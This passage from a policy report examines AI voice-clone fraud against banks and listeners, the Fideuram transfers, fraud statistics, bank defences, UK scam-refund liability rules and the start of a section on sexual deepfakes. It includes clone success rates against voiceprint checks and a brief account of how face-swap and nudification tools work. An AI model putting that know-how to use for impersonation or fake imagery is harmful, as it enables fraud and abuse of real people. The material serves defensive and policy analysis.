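| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the clones' scores overlap with those of real customers. Even the least successful program, with a 43.1% chance per attempt, would be a serious threat if a bank allowed several attempts, because three independent tries would succeed at least once 82% of the time.

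The exact rates may not apply to a real bank. Hong and colleagues trained the verification model themselves, and a bank's system may include extra checks for synthetic speech. They also fed in the clones as digital files, whereas a telephone line narrows and compresses the sound. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists the limited testing of such distortions as a weakness of the experiment. Twenty minutes of speech is also far more than the 5 to 60 seconds Speechify asks for, so a fraudster with one short video of the victim might do worse.

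American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* recounts how journalists at Vice and The Wall Street Journal used AI-cloned voices to get past banks' voice checks in 2023. These single cases show that the attack can work against systems in use, but they don't establish how often it succeeds.

### Clones against listeners

To deceive a customer or an employee, a voice clone has to sound convincing to a person. Researchers have tested this by asking listeners whether two recordings come from the same speaker, or whether a single recording is real or artificial.

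Barrington and colleagues did both, using ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 220 people. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which people judged recordings from 138 speech-generating systems. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, such as a warning of bank fraud, read by human speakers and by generic AI voices.

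| Test | Listeners | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same speaker? | About 80% took a clone and the original for the same person |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real or AI? | Right on 61% of clones and 67% of real voices |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Real or AI? | Right on 71% of fakes and 64% of real voices |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Real or AI? | Right on 37.5% of all clips |

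Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the real-or-AI question. The same-speaker test is the closest to a scam call, because the researchers did not tell those listeners that some voices might be artificial. When the listeners heard two different people with similar voices, they typically said "same" in only about one case in nine, so they were not simply answering "same" every time.

The result below 50% comes from a small test with 16 clips, two human speakers and two AI voices. One stilted human speaker alone could have lowered the score. The scripts also had the same "uh" and "um" in the human and AI versions, which removed a clue that many listeners rely on.

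Most of these tests used strangers' voices. A grandmother might do better with her grandson's voice, which she has known for years, but the little evidence available isn't reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews a study in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the listeners knew. The listeners correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

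Telling customers to listen more carefully could also do harm. In an earlier version of the same game, in 2021, players correctly identified 72.7% of real recordings. In 2026, players identified only 64.1%, while their success with fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech, though some of the real recordings came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, which may explain part of the drop. Such distrust would be a problem for banks because their fraud teams also phone customers, and a warning won't help a customer who thinks the bank employee's voice is fake.

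### The Fideuram transfers

The largest recent case involved an employee at the very top of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram in a scheme that began in February 2026. Both banks declined to comment.

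Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini believed it and told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

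Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. They recovered about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing after passing through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. The published figures don't account for another €6 million or so. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

The fraudsters never faced a voiceprint system, so a better one would have made no difference. Passkeys or a code from an app would not have helped either if they only confirmed that the order came from the chairman, because he really had given it.

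A *call-back* would probably have stopped the fraud. Somebody at Fideuram could have phoned Messina on a number the bank already held and asked about the transaction. The quality of the clone would not have mattered, because the fraudsters would not have been on the line. The lawyer's call came from the same people as the message, so it only looked like independent confirmation. An incoming video call can be faked too. Müller and Choong mention a $25 million theft in which a finance worker paid out after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

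A second approver might have stopped the fraud, depending on what that person had to check. Suppose a convincing story fools one person in five. Two people who investigate it independently will both be fooled one time in 25. If the second person only confirms that the first one approved, the fraud still succeeds one time in five. A finance department is in a weak position to investigate an order from the chairman, so the rule has to require junior staff to make the call-back no matter who gave the order.

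Fideuram detected the irregularities quickly, but after money had left the bank. If it had held the first payment to each new foreign account for a day, it might have detected them while it still had the money, even if no one had doubted the story.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first tried to measure AI's part in online crime in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints.

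The centre marked a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI. Victims who did not suspect that a voice was cloned would not mention AI, and better clones are less likely to raise suspicion. Many victims also never complain to the FBI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore describes the $893 million as a minimum.

The true figure is probably higher, but the count could also include scams that did not use AI. Victims can be wrong about whether a scammer used AI, and some may have mentioned it only because a fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program.

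American Banker quotes an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI enabled $12.3 billion in US fraud losses in 2023. That is nearly 14 times the FBI's count for 2025, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing.

The FBI's figure covers false social media profiles, forged identity documents and fake videos as well as voice cloning, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

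| Type of complaint mentioning AI | Reported loss in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $30 million |
| Technical support fraud | $19 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million |
| Distress scams, including the grandparent scam | Just over $5 million |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI total. Distress scams, where cloning matters most, make up less than 1%. The AI figure for business email compromise is about 1% of the $3 billion that IC3 recorded for all such fraud, and it can include cases where a chatbot wrote the emails and no voice was cloned. The money taken from Fideuram was worth $108 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, more than three times that US figure for business email compromise. One or two large frauds could therefore greatly increase next year's figure if somebody recognised that a voice had been cloned.

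*When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) reports that India has no separate national count either. It describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees within an hour to a caller who sounded like an acquaintance with a relative in hospital. He made the right check only after paying, when he phoned the real acquaintance and learned that the acquaintance had never called.

### How banks have responded

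Banks had good reasons to adopt voiceprints. HSBC UK (2021) said that its Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year and that 2.8 million customers were actively using it. These are the bank's own figures, from before voice cloning became cheap. Still, a fraudster who has stolen a customer's date of birth but hasn't cloned their voice will usually fail a voiceprint check and may well pass security questions.

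The journalists' tests in 2023 gave banks a public warning. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, also alerted banks to fraud involving deepfakes, though mainly to forged identity documents. By spring 2025, a third of the 125 executives American Banker surveyed at banks, credit unions and payment companies had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their procedures, while 47% were preparing for such attacks and 20% had no formal plan.

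In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for banks to accept a voiceprint as proof of identity. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'* (2025). The laboratory tests suggest this is slightly too strong, since some clones fail, but a voice check that accepts half of the clones offers little protection.

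NIST published its new standard the same month. It permits fingerprint and face recognition under certain conditions, always together with a physical device, but forbids voice comparison. EPIC, a US privacy group, had warned NIST during the drafting that AI would make voices and faces easier to fake. The standard is for government agencies, so banks do not have to follow it.

Some large banks still use voiceprints to verify customers. HSBC still offered Voice ID on its UK website in May 2026 and told customers there that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". Chase offered voiceprint verification to most customers in June, according to *Security as unique as your voice*. Chase creates the voiceprint during an ordinary call, unless the customer prefers to answer extra security questions.

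In July, HSBC's *Voice ID* page for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man told customers that once they have entered an account or card number, they need only their voice to get into telephone banking. An account number is hardly secret, because people give it to anyone who needs to pay them. HSBC says the system can help detect impersonators and recordings. The banks' websites may not reflect current call-centre practice, and either bank may demand more proof before a large payment. But neither was telling customers that voice clones had weakened the check.

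Suppliers disagree as well. Amazon stopped selling its voice identification service for call centres to new customers in May 2025 and planned to end it a year later. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed too little investment, and Amazon recommended another supplier, so the closure doesn't show that Amazon had lost faith in voiceprints. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) that its own call-centre product would offer voice identification from September 2026, promising less fraud and lower staff costs.

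### Replacing or reinforcing the voiceprint

Many banks are keeping the voiceprint but adding other checks, such as a PIN. This helps if a fraudster is unlikely to pass both. If one fraudster in ten knows the customer's PIN and half of all voice clones pass, one in twenty will get through when the bank requires both. The voiceprint then halves the risk compared with a PIN alone, which is useful but much less than HSBC's customers might expect.

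*App confirmation* relies on something the customer has, their registered phone. When a caller asks to make a payment, the bank sends a request to the app on that phone for the customer to approve. A fraudster with a perfect voice clone but no access to the phone can't make the payment unless the customer approves the request. The request should therefore state the amount and the recipient.

A code sent by text message is weaker because the customer can read it out to a fraudster who claims to be from the bank. NIST does not count any code that a person types in as resistant to phishing, and it puts extra restrictions on codes sent over the telephone network.

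A *passkey* lets a customer log in without a code. The customer's device stores a private key and the bank stores a matching public key. At each login, the bank sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The device ties the key to the bank's real web address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the bank would accept. Chase is introducing passkeys, according to Mobile ID World's *JPMorgan Chase Enhances Mobile Banking Security with Anti-Deepfake Measures and Passkeys*. Passkeys protect logins, so a telephone bank can use them only by sending the caller to the app or website.

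Both methods exclude customers without a suitable phone, who are often the older people fraudsters prefer to target. A bank has to offer these customers, and anyone who has lost a device, another way to verify their identity. If that way is a voiceprint, a fraudster with a cloned voice can get in by claiming to have lost the phone. Call-backs are a better fallback, as long as the bank delays payments after any change to the registered number. Otherwise the fraudster can change the number and then answer the call.

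None of these identity checks protects a customer who is fooled by a cloned voice, because the customer will unlock their own phone and approve the payment themselves.

| Check | Clone calls the bank | Clone calls a customer | Clone calls an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back on a known number | Strong | Strong, if the customer makes it | Strong |
| App confirmation or passkey | Strong | No help | Helps only if the supposed requester must confirm |
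| Second approver | Rare for personal accounts | Rare for personal accounts | Strong, if independent |
| Payment delay | Limits the loss | Gives time for doubts | Gives time for doubts |
| Clone detector | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Delays work against all three attacks because they don't depend on recognising the fraud immediately. They are also more reliable than trying to recover the money after it has been sent. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers tried to stop $1.16 billion and froze 58% of it. Fideuram recovered a similar share, 56%. Delays inconvenience honest customers, but a bank will accept this more readily where it must reimburse victims.

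### Clone detectors

A *clone detector* checks a recording for traces left by speech-generating software. In Müller and Choong's game, a detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players were. Müller also works for Resemble AI, one of the companies whose cloned speech appeared in the game.

Detectors do much worse on voices cloned with software that wasn't used in their training. Hong and colleagues measured this with the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of clones it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the programs used in its training. The rate was 24.84% on 326 recordings that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems. Background noise raised the rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings lowered it to 2.55%.

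A hypothetical bank might receive 100,000 calls a day, 20 of them from clones. With an error rate of 0.83%, it would catch practically all the clones but wrongly flag about 830 customers. At 24.84%, it would catch 15 clones and wrongly flag nearly 25,000 customers. Neither detector would justify refusing a caller, but the better one could still be useful if a flag only triggered a request to confirm in the app, which takes a few seconds.

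Hong and colleagues also tested their detector on ASVspoof 2021 LA, a public set of real and fake speech sent over telephone networks. Its equal error rate there was 3.48%, but the fakes come from software at least five years old. The company Podonos has made a newer public benchmark with 4,524 clips, including a version with the narrow frequency range and compression of ordinary phone calls. In November 2026 the benchmark still had no results for the telephone versions, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector.

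Protecting customers who receive scam calls at home would require the phone or the telephone company to analyse private calls, which Barrington and colleagues note would raise privacy concerns.

### The four dates for voice verification

| Date | Voiceprint checks |
|---|---|
| Capability publicly available | 2023 at the latest |
| Misuse documented at scale | No count of clones used against voiceprint systems |
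| Defence in force | July 2025 in the US federal standard; not by mid-2026 at HSBC or Chase |
| Fall in harm measured | None |

The hypothetical bank described earlier needed 16 months to replace its voice check. HSBC and Chase were still inviting customers to enrol in their voice checks in mid-2026, well over two years after the journalists' tests. A company that already required call-backs and two approvers for large payments has a negative lag, meaning its defence was in place before the threat appeared.

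The blank in the second row may help explain the delay. A bank that has seen few losses from cloned callers has little reason to give up a system that saves staff time and stops ordinary impostors. Outsiders can't judge whether keeping the system is sensible, because banks don't routinely publish how many fraudulent callers passed a voiceprint check. Banks could work out the number by checking their own recordings to see how callers got into the accounts that fraudsters emptied by telephone.

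## Who pays for a scam: moving losses onto banks

In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a fraudster deceives the victim into sending money. The victim may be a grandmother who believes a cloned voice, or someone who pays a false invoice, puts money into a sham investment or buys goods that never arrive. In many countries the victim bears the loss unless the bank chooses to refund it. Since October 2024 the UK has required banks to refund most victims, which gives banks a financial reason to stop these payments.

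### How liability changes a bank's decisions

Suppose a bank could buy a system that holds suspicious payments. The system would cost £2 million a year and prevent £3 million of its customers' losses, so it is worth having. But the bank will compare the cost with its own saving:

**bank's saving = share of the losses it bears × losses prevented**

| Share of losses the bank bears | Bank's saving | Gain or loss after paying for the system |
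|---|---|---|
| 17% | £0.51 million | £1.49 million loss |
| 50% | £1.5 million | £0.5 million loss |
| 100% | £3 million | £1 million gain |

A bank that refunds few victims would lose money by protecting them. The middle row shows a drawback of splitting the loss between two banks, which is that each keeps only half of what its own precautions save. But splitting the loss also gives the bank holding the fraudster's account a reason to act. That bank can turn away suspicious applicants and freeze stolen money, which the victim's bank cannot do.

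### Who can avoid a scam most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place each loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent it at the least expense. That party will take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and will otherwise pay for the harm. Lawmakers then don't have to work out which precautions are best.

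In an AI-assisted scam, there are several candidates:

| Party | A fairly cheap precaution | Problem with making this party pay |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Check that the speaker agreed to the cloning | Often nobody knows which model made the voice |
| Telephone company | Block calls from forged numbers | It sees neither the lie nor the payment |
| Online platform | Check advertisers and remove fake profiles | The victim may have met the fraudster elsewhere |
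| Victim's bank | Question or delay an unusual payment | It will also delay honest payments |
| Fraudster's bank | Screen new accounts and freeze suspicious money | The money may leave within minutes |
| Customer | Phone the real grandchild | A frightened person may not think of it |

The customer's precaution is the cheapest, since a phone call costs almost nothing. But Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test to ask who is best placed to compare the cost of a harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. A large bank deals with thousands of scams a year, while a customer may meet a convincing one only once. The bank is also easy to identify afterwards because every transfer leaves a record.

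When a hosted service clones a voice without checking consent, its provider may be the party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost. But if hosted services had to pay for these losses, fraudsters could switch to an open-weight model. The provider also has no low-cost way to prevent misuse when a request looks innocent, such as one for a payment reminder.

Platforms are stronger candidates than banks to bear scam losses, because removing one fraudulent advertisement can protect everyone who would have seen it, whereas banks have to stop the resulting payments one at a time. In UK data, scams that start on online platforms account for 69% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases and 30% of the money lost. Those that start with calls and texts account for 12% of cases but 31% of the money.

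### The UK refund rule

In 2016 the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about bank-transfer scams to the Payment Systems Regulator, the UK body that oversees payment networks. A voluntary refund code followed in May 2019, and most major banks signed it. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee. Parliament made refunds compulsory through a 2023 law, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024.

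The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It applies to Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, and the Bank of England set similar terms for CHAPS, a system for large payments. Its main terms are:

- **Refund.** The victim's bank must normally repay the money within five business days. It can pause the clock to gather information, but must decide within 35.
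- **Shared cost.** The bank that received the payment owes half of the refund.
- **Limits.** Banks need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- **Care.** A bank may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, delaying the report or refusing to answer reasonable questions about the claim.
- **Vulnerability.** The bank can't apply the excess or the care test to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

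If a vulnerable British grandmother sends £4,000 to a fraudster's UK account, her bank repays all of it and recovers £2,000 from the fraudster's bank. The rule doesn't cover payments to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary commercial disputes. It also wouldn't cover a case like Fideuram's, because a large company sent the money, mostly to foreign accounts.

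The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it to £85,000 after consulting the industry. The cut has had less effect than its size suggests, because only 108 refundable claims exceeded the new cap in the first year and banks voluntarily repaid about a third of the amount above it. More such claims may follow, since large investment scams often take a long time to surface.

### What changed in the first year

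Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, drew on data from 23 payment firms, a survey and 25 interviews. Firms had added monitoring, customer warnings, payment holds and checks on accounts that might be receiving stolen money. One firm outside the old voluntary code said its new liability had prompted a review led by the chief executive. The firm bought new detection models, began holding risky payments, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast.

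Firms that had signed the code already refunded many victims, so the rule changed less for them. The rule may even have reduced what they save by stopping a customer's payment to a scammer, because they can now recover half of each refund. But it also made them liable for scam payments received by accounts they hold, which few firms had refunded before. One of these firms told Frontier Economics that without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its controls on incoming payments at the time.

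To measure the rule's effect on fraud, the consultants compared April to December 2023 with the year after the rule began. They dated each scam by its payment date, counted only losses reported within six months, and adjusted for a yearly summer peak. The value of APP fraud fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 a year, but the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams.

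Frontier Economics estimated that the rule adds £44–56 million a year to payment firms' costs, compared with the £73 million benefit. Most of the added cost went on fraud prevention, and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. The net benefit is therefore £17–29 million a year. The cost figures are based on firms' own estimates, and firms found it hard to separate spending due to the rule from spending they would have done anyway.

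Refunds don't count as a cost in this calculation because they move a loss from a customer to a bank without changing its size. Firms refunded about the same total as before, since they repaid a larger share of a smaller total loss.

Frontier Economics also reports a consumer benefit of £73 million a year. Of this, £34 million comes from the fall in fraud and is money that victims would previously have lost without a refund. The other £39 million comes from firms refunding a larger share of losses. The benefit is the same size as the fall in fraud because firms' total refund bill didn't change, so the whole saving went to customers. Adding the benefit to the fall in fraud would count the same gain twice.

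The firms therefore paid mainly for prevention and administration. They may eventually pass these costs on through higher fees or lower interest on savings, and all customers would then pay for protection that works partly like insurance. The burden was also uneven, with annual refund costs falling or rising by less than 0.5% of revenue at most firms but rising by 2.6% of revenue at one.

### Whether the rule caused the fall

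The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no similar group of firms without it to use as a comparison. Without the rule, fraud might have fallen anyway, or it might have risen. Frontier Economics thinks a rise is more likely, partly because AI gives fraudsters better tools, so it considers its estimate of the benefit conservative. But nobody can measure what would have happened. The evaluation also doesn't separate AI-assisted scams from others.

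To test whether liability caused the fall in fraud, the consultants looked at where fraud fell most. If liability was the cause, the firms with the most fraud should have improved the most, since they had the most to lose.

| Fraud measured | Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money arriving in the firm's accounts | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
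| Scam money leaving customers' accounts | Fell by 43% to 88% | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

This pattern fits the theory, but it also has other explanations. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to be closer to average the next, even if they change nothing. Firms with weak controls also had the most room to improve, and other regulators were pressing them to do so. The falls at the worst firms seem too large and consistent to be chance alone, and the interviews support a real effect, but neither shows how much of the £73 million is due to the rule.

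The timing is also ambiguous. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts losses in the first half of 2024 at £145 million, down 18% from a year earlier, before the rule started in October. The regulator had settled the terms in December 2023, so firms may have been preparing. But the drop could equally have come from something else, such as the UK's extension of a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient. Later in October, after the rule had started, a separate law also gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

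A comparison with Ireland, which had no equivalent of the UK's refund rule, is mildly encouraging. APP scams rose from 35% of Irish payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45%, or €74.8 million, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. Over 10% of people in Ireland reported being victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). But Ireland differs from the UK in too many other ways to serve as a proper control.

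British banks dispute that fraud has fallen. Their trade association, UK Finance (2026), found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and it includes business and international payments. Suppose a man pays into a fake investment in March 2024, realises it is a scam in September 2025, and his bank closes the claim that December. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, while Frontier Economics leaves it out of its comparison because he took more than six months to report it.

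Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. When Frontier Economics removed investment scams and arranged its own data by claim date, the two sources broadly agreed. But APP losses rose again in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Scams from before the rule account for less of the total as time passes, so if losses keep rising through 2027, the most likely reasons are that scams that take a long time to surface have grown despite the rule, or that the early improvement didn't last.

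### Three published refund rates

Official sources put the share of money that victims get back at 65%, 88% or 97%, depending mainly on which losses they count.

| Rate | Published by | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Frontier Economics | All confirmed APP losses in firms' data, including many that the rule doesn't cover |
| 88% | The regulator's public dashboard | Claims that firms judged at least partly refundable |
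| 97% | The regulator's July 2026 statement | "In-scope" claims, with no calculation given |

Suppose customers lose £100 million and get £65 million back, a refund rate of 65%. If firms reject claims worth £26 million altogether, the rate on the remaining £74 million is 88%. That £74 million still includes some money that firms need not repay, such as the excess and amounts above the cap (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Excluding those amounts too would raise the rate further, which might be how the regulator arrived at 97%.

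The lowest figure is the best guide to how much stolen money victims recover. It is also the only one of the three with a comparable figure from before the rule, 54%. The 88% figure covers only claims that firms accepted, so it doesn't measure whether firms reject too many.

Some firms reject far more claims than others. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value as commercial disputes, while others rejected 2% or less on that basis. One consumer group told Frontier Economics about two customers whose cases had the same facts. One got a refund within five days, while the other's bank refused.

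### Displacement, delays and careless customers

Fraudsters can respond to the rule by moving to payments it doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Frontier Economics tested a scenario in which the rule caused the whole £39 million increase. It also added £18 million to the benefit by assuming that scams that take longer to come to light had fallen as much as the others. Together, these adjustments change the estimated net benefit from £17–29 million a year to between −£4 million and £8 million.

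On these assumptions, the rule roughly breaks even. Frontier Economics still thinks the overall benefit is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown and because the figures leave out distress. In a survey for the regulator, 85% of victims described lasting effects such as anxiety or loss of trust, which a refund may not fix.

Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from an estimated £59 million to £153 million. This is weaker evidence of displacement, because these scams were already growing before the regulator settled the rule, and their value has fallen slightly since it took effect. Many firms also count them in their general APP figures, so the main estimate already includes some of them.

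The calculation also omits the cost of delaying honest payments. Firms told the consultants that they now ask more questions and freeze more payments, especially large or unusual ones, but didn't provide comparable figures for how many of those payments were legitimate. Before the rule began, the regulator estimated that such delays would cost £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that from the headline net benefit would leave between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million. A single wrongly held payment can be serious for a small business if it means staff aren't paid on time.

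Some banks had also warned that customers would take less care once they expected refunds, but there is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care and 0.5% by value because the customer had invented the scam, though these low rates are weak evidence that customers are careful, since some banks say gross negligence is too hard to prove. A January 2025 survey provides better evidence, as only 24% of people knew the policy existed, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they haven't heard of. This could change as the policy becomes better known.

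### Firms where scams begin

The UK rule does not require platforms or telephone companies to pay any part of the refunds, even though most scams reach victims through them. A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement pays to find it and loses the advertiser's fee, while the banks avoid paying refunds. By Calabresi's reasoning, this leaves some of the cheapest precautions to firms that gain little from taking them.

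The UK regulates platforms separately, through the Online Safety Act of 2023. But the act's rules on fraudulent advertising will not be enforced until at least 2027, according to Ramsey's Which? article *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. In its roadmap, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to publish data in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting such data every year. Publishing the data may embarrass platforms, but it doesn't make them pay for scam losses. The regulator's similar comparisons of banks had little direct effect on what most banks did.

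### Other countries' rules

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework spreads responsibility more widely. Parliament passed it in February 2025 to make banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms take reasonable steps against scams. Firms that fail to do so can be fined more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. The duties bind an industry only after a minister designates it. In late 2025 the Australian Treasury planned to start with these three industries from July 2026 and add detailed codes later.

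Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a victim types login details into a fake website and the fraudster then makes the payment. If the bank broke one of its listed duties, such as sending an immediate alert, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company didn't, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover victims who send the money themselves. To protect some of them, the police have been able since July 2025 to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe that a caller is a fraudster.

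European Union negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but its refund rules do not yet apply. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, and will also be liable if they lack the required fraud controls. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to reimburse the bank. Meanwhile, the European Commission is using its existing powers, and in December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

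In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits customers' losses from *unauthorised* transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly. It protects customers when a fraudster uses a stolen password to move their money, but generally not when a fraudster tricks them into sending it themselves. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have covered such payments and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, but that Congress did not pass it.

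The grandparent scam shows how much the systems differ:

| Place | Does a deceived grandmother get her money back? | Who can have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually, if the payment stays within the UK | Both banks |
| Australia, once the duties apply | Only if a firm broke its duties | Banks, telephone companies, platforms |
| Singapore | Not under the framework | Banks and telephone companies, for phishing only |
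| EU, once the new rules apply | Only if the bank lacked required controls | Banks, and platforms that ignored known fraud |
| US | Generally not under federal law | Banks, for unauthorised transfers |

The UK approach resembles *strict liability*, under which a firm pays even if it did nothing wrong. Australia and Singapore make payment depend on fault. A fault-based system can cover more industries without making each of them compensate every victim, but the authorities have to define adequate precautions and update them as scams change. A British bank has to cover the loss from a new kind of voice clone even if no regulator foresaw it. Strict liability therefore suits fast-changing AI better, though only for the payments it covers.

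### AI providers

None of these five systems makes AI providers, as such, pay for scams. A company that owns both a platform and a model might have to pay as a platform, but a company that only sells cloned voices would not. The FTC came closer in February 2024, when it proposed a ban on supplying a product while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers use it for illegal impersonation. Its announcement gave AI image, video and text generators as examples. The ban would have exposed providers to enforcement but not created a general right to refunds.

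A narrow duty on AI providers would be easier to justify than making them pay a share of every loss. A voice-cloning company that skips consent checks could be liable when investigators trace a fraudulent recording to it, as they did with the call that faked the US president's voice. This would give providers a reason to take a cheap precaution without requiring them to detect misuse that nobody could see. But it would bring victims little money, because many scam calls leave no recording and fraudsters who use open-weight models leave no provider account to trace. A levy on all providers could raise more, but a uniform rate would give none of them a reason to be more careful.

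### The four dates for scam liability

| Date | Bank-transfer scams in the UK | AI-assisted scams in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Capability publicly available | 2008, with near-instant transfers | November 2022 for chatbots; 2023 at the latest for voice cloning |
| Misuse documented at scale | 2017, when the banking industry began counting | No separate count |
| Defence in force | October 2024 | October 2024, under the same rule |
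| Fall in harm measured | July 2026, though UK Finance disputes it | None |

The adaptation lag is 1 year 11 months if measured from ChatGPT's release, shorter than the University of Sydney's for assessment. But the UK was already trying to solve an older problem, as Google was with its rules for bulk senders. The lag is more than 16 years if measured from the start of near-instant transfers, and half of that time passed after Which? complained. The 2019 code protected many customers during that time, but it doesn't count as the third date because it was voluntary for banks.

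## Sexual deepfakes and removal by platforms

Unlike a scam victim's financial loss, the harm done when classmates see a fake nude picture can't be reversed with a refund. Platforms therefore try to take down sexual *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made images or videos of real people) before many people see them. Some governments now ban the software that makes them, and US and UK laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) cover these fakes as well as real photographs.

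### From face swaps to nudification apps

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos that appeared to show famous actresses. Such programs train one network, an *encoder*, to reduce any face to a short description of its expression and angle. Two *decoders* each learn to draw one person's face from that description. To make a fake, the program encodes the face of the performer in the original video and passes the description to the actress's decoder, which draws her face with the performer's expression. Training took hundreds of pictures of the target, so most early victims were celebrities.

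Reddit banned the forum for sexual deepfake videos in February 2018, according to reporting cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). A website called MrDeepfakes opened a week later and became one of the main places to share them (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026).

*Nudification* apps make a fake nude from a single ordinary photograph of a person. The software marks the clothed areas, and an image model replaces them with an invented naked body. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude did this to pictures of women. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. In 2020, the security company Sensity found that users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

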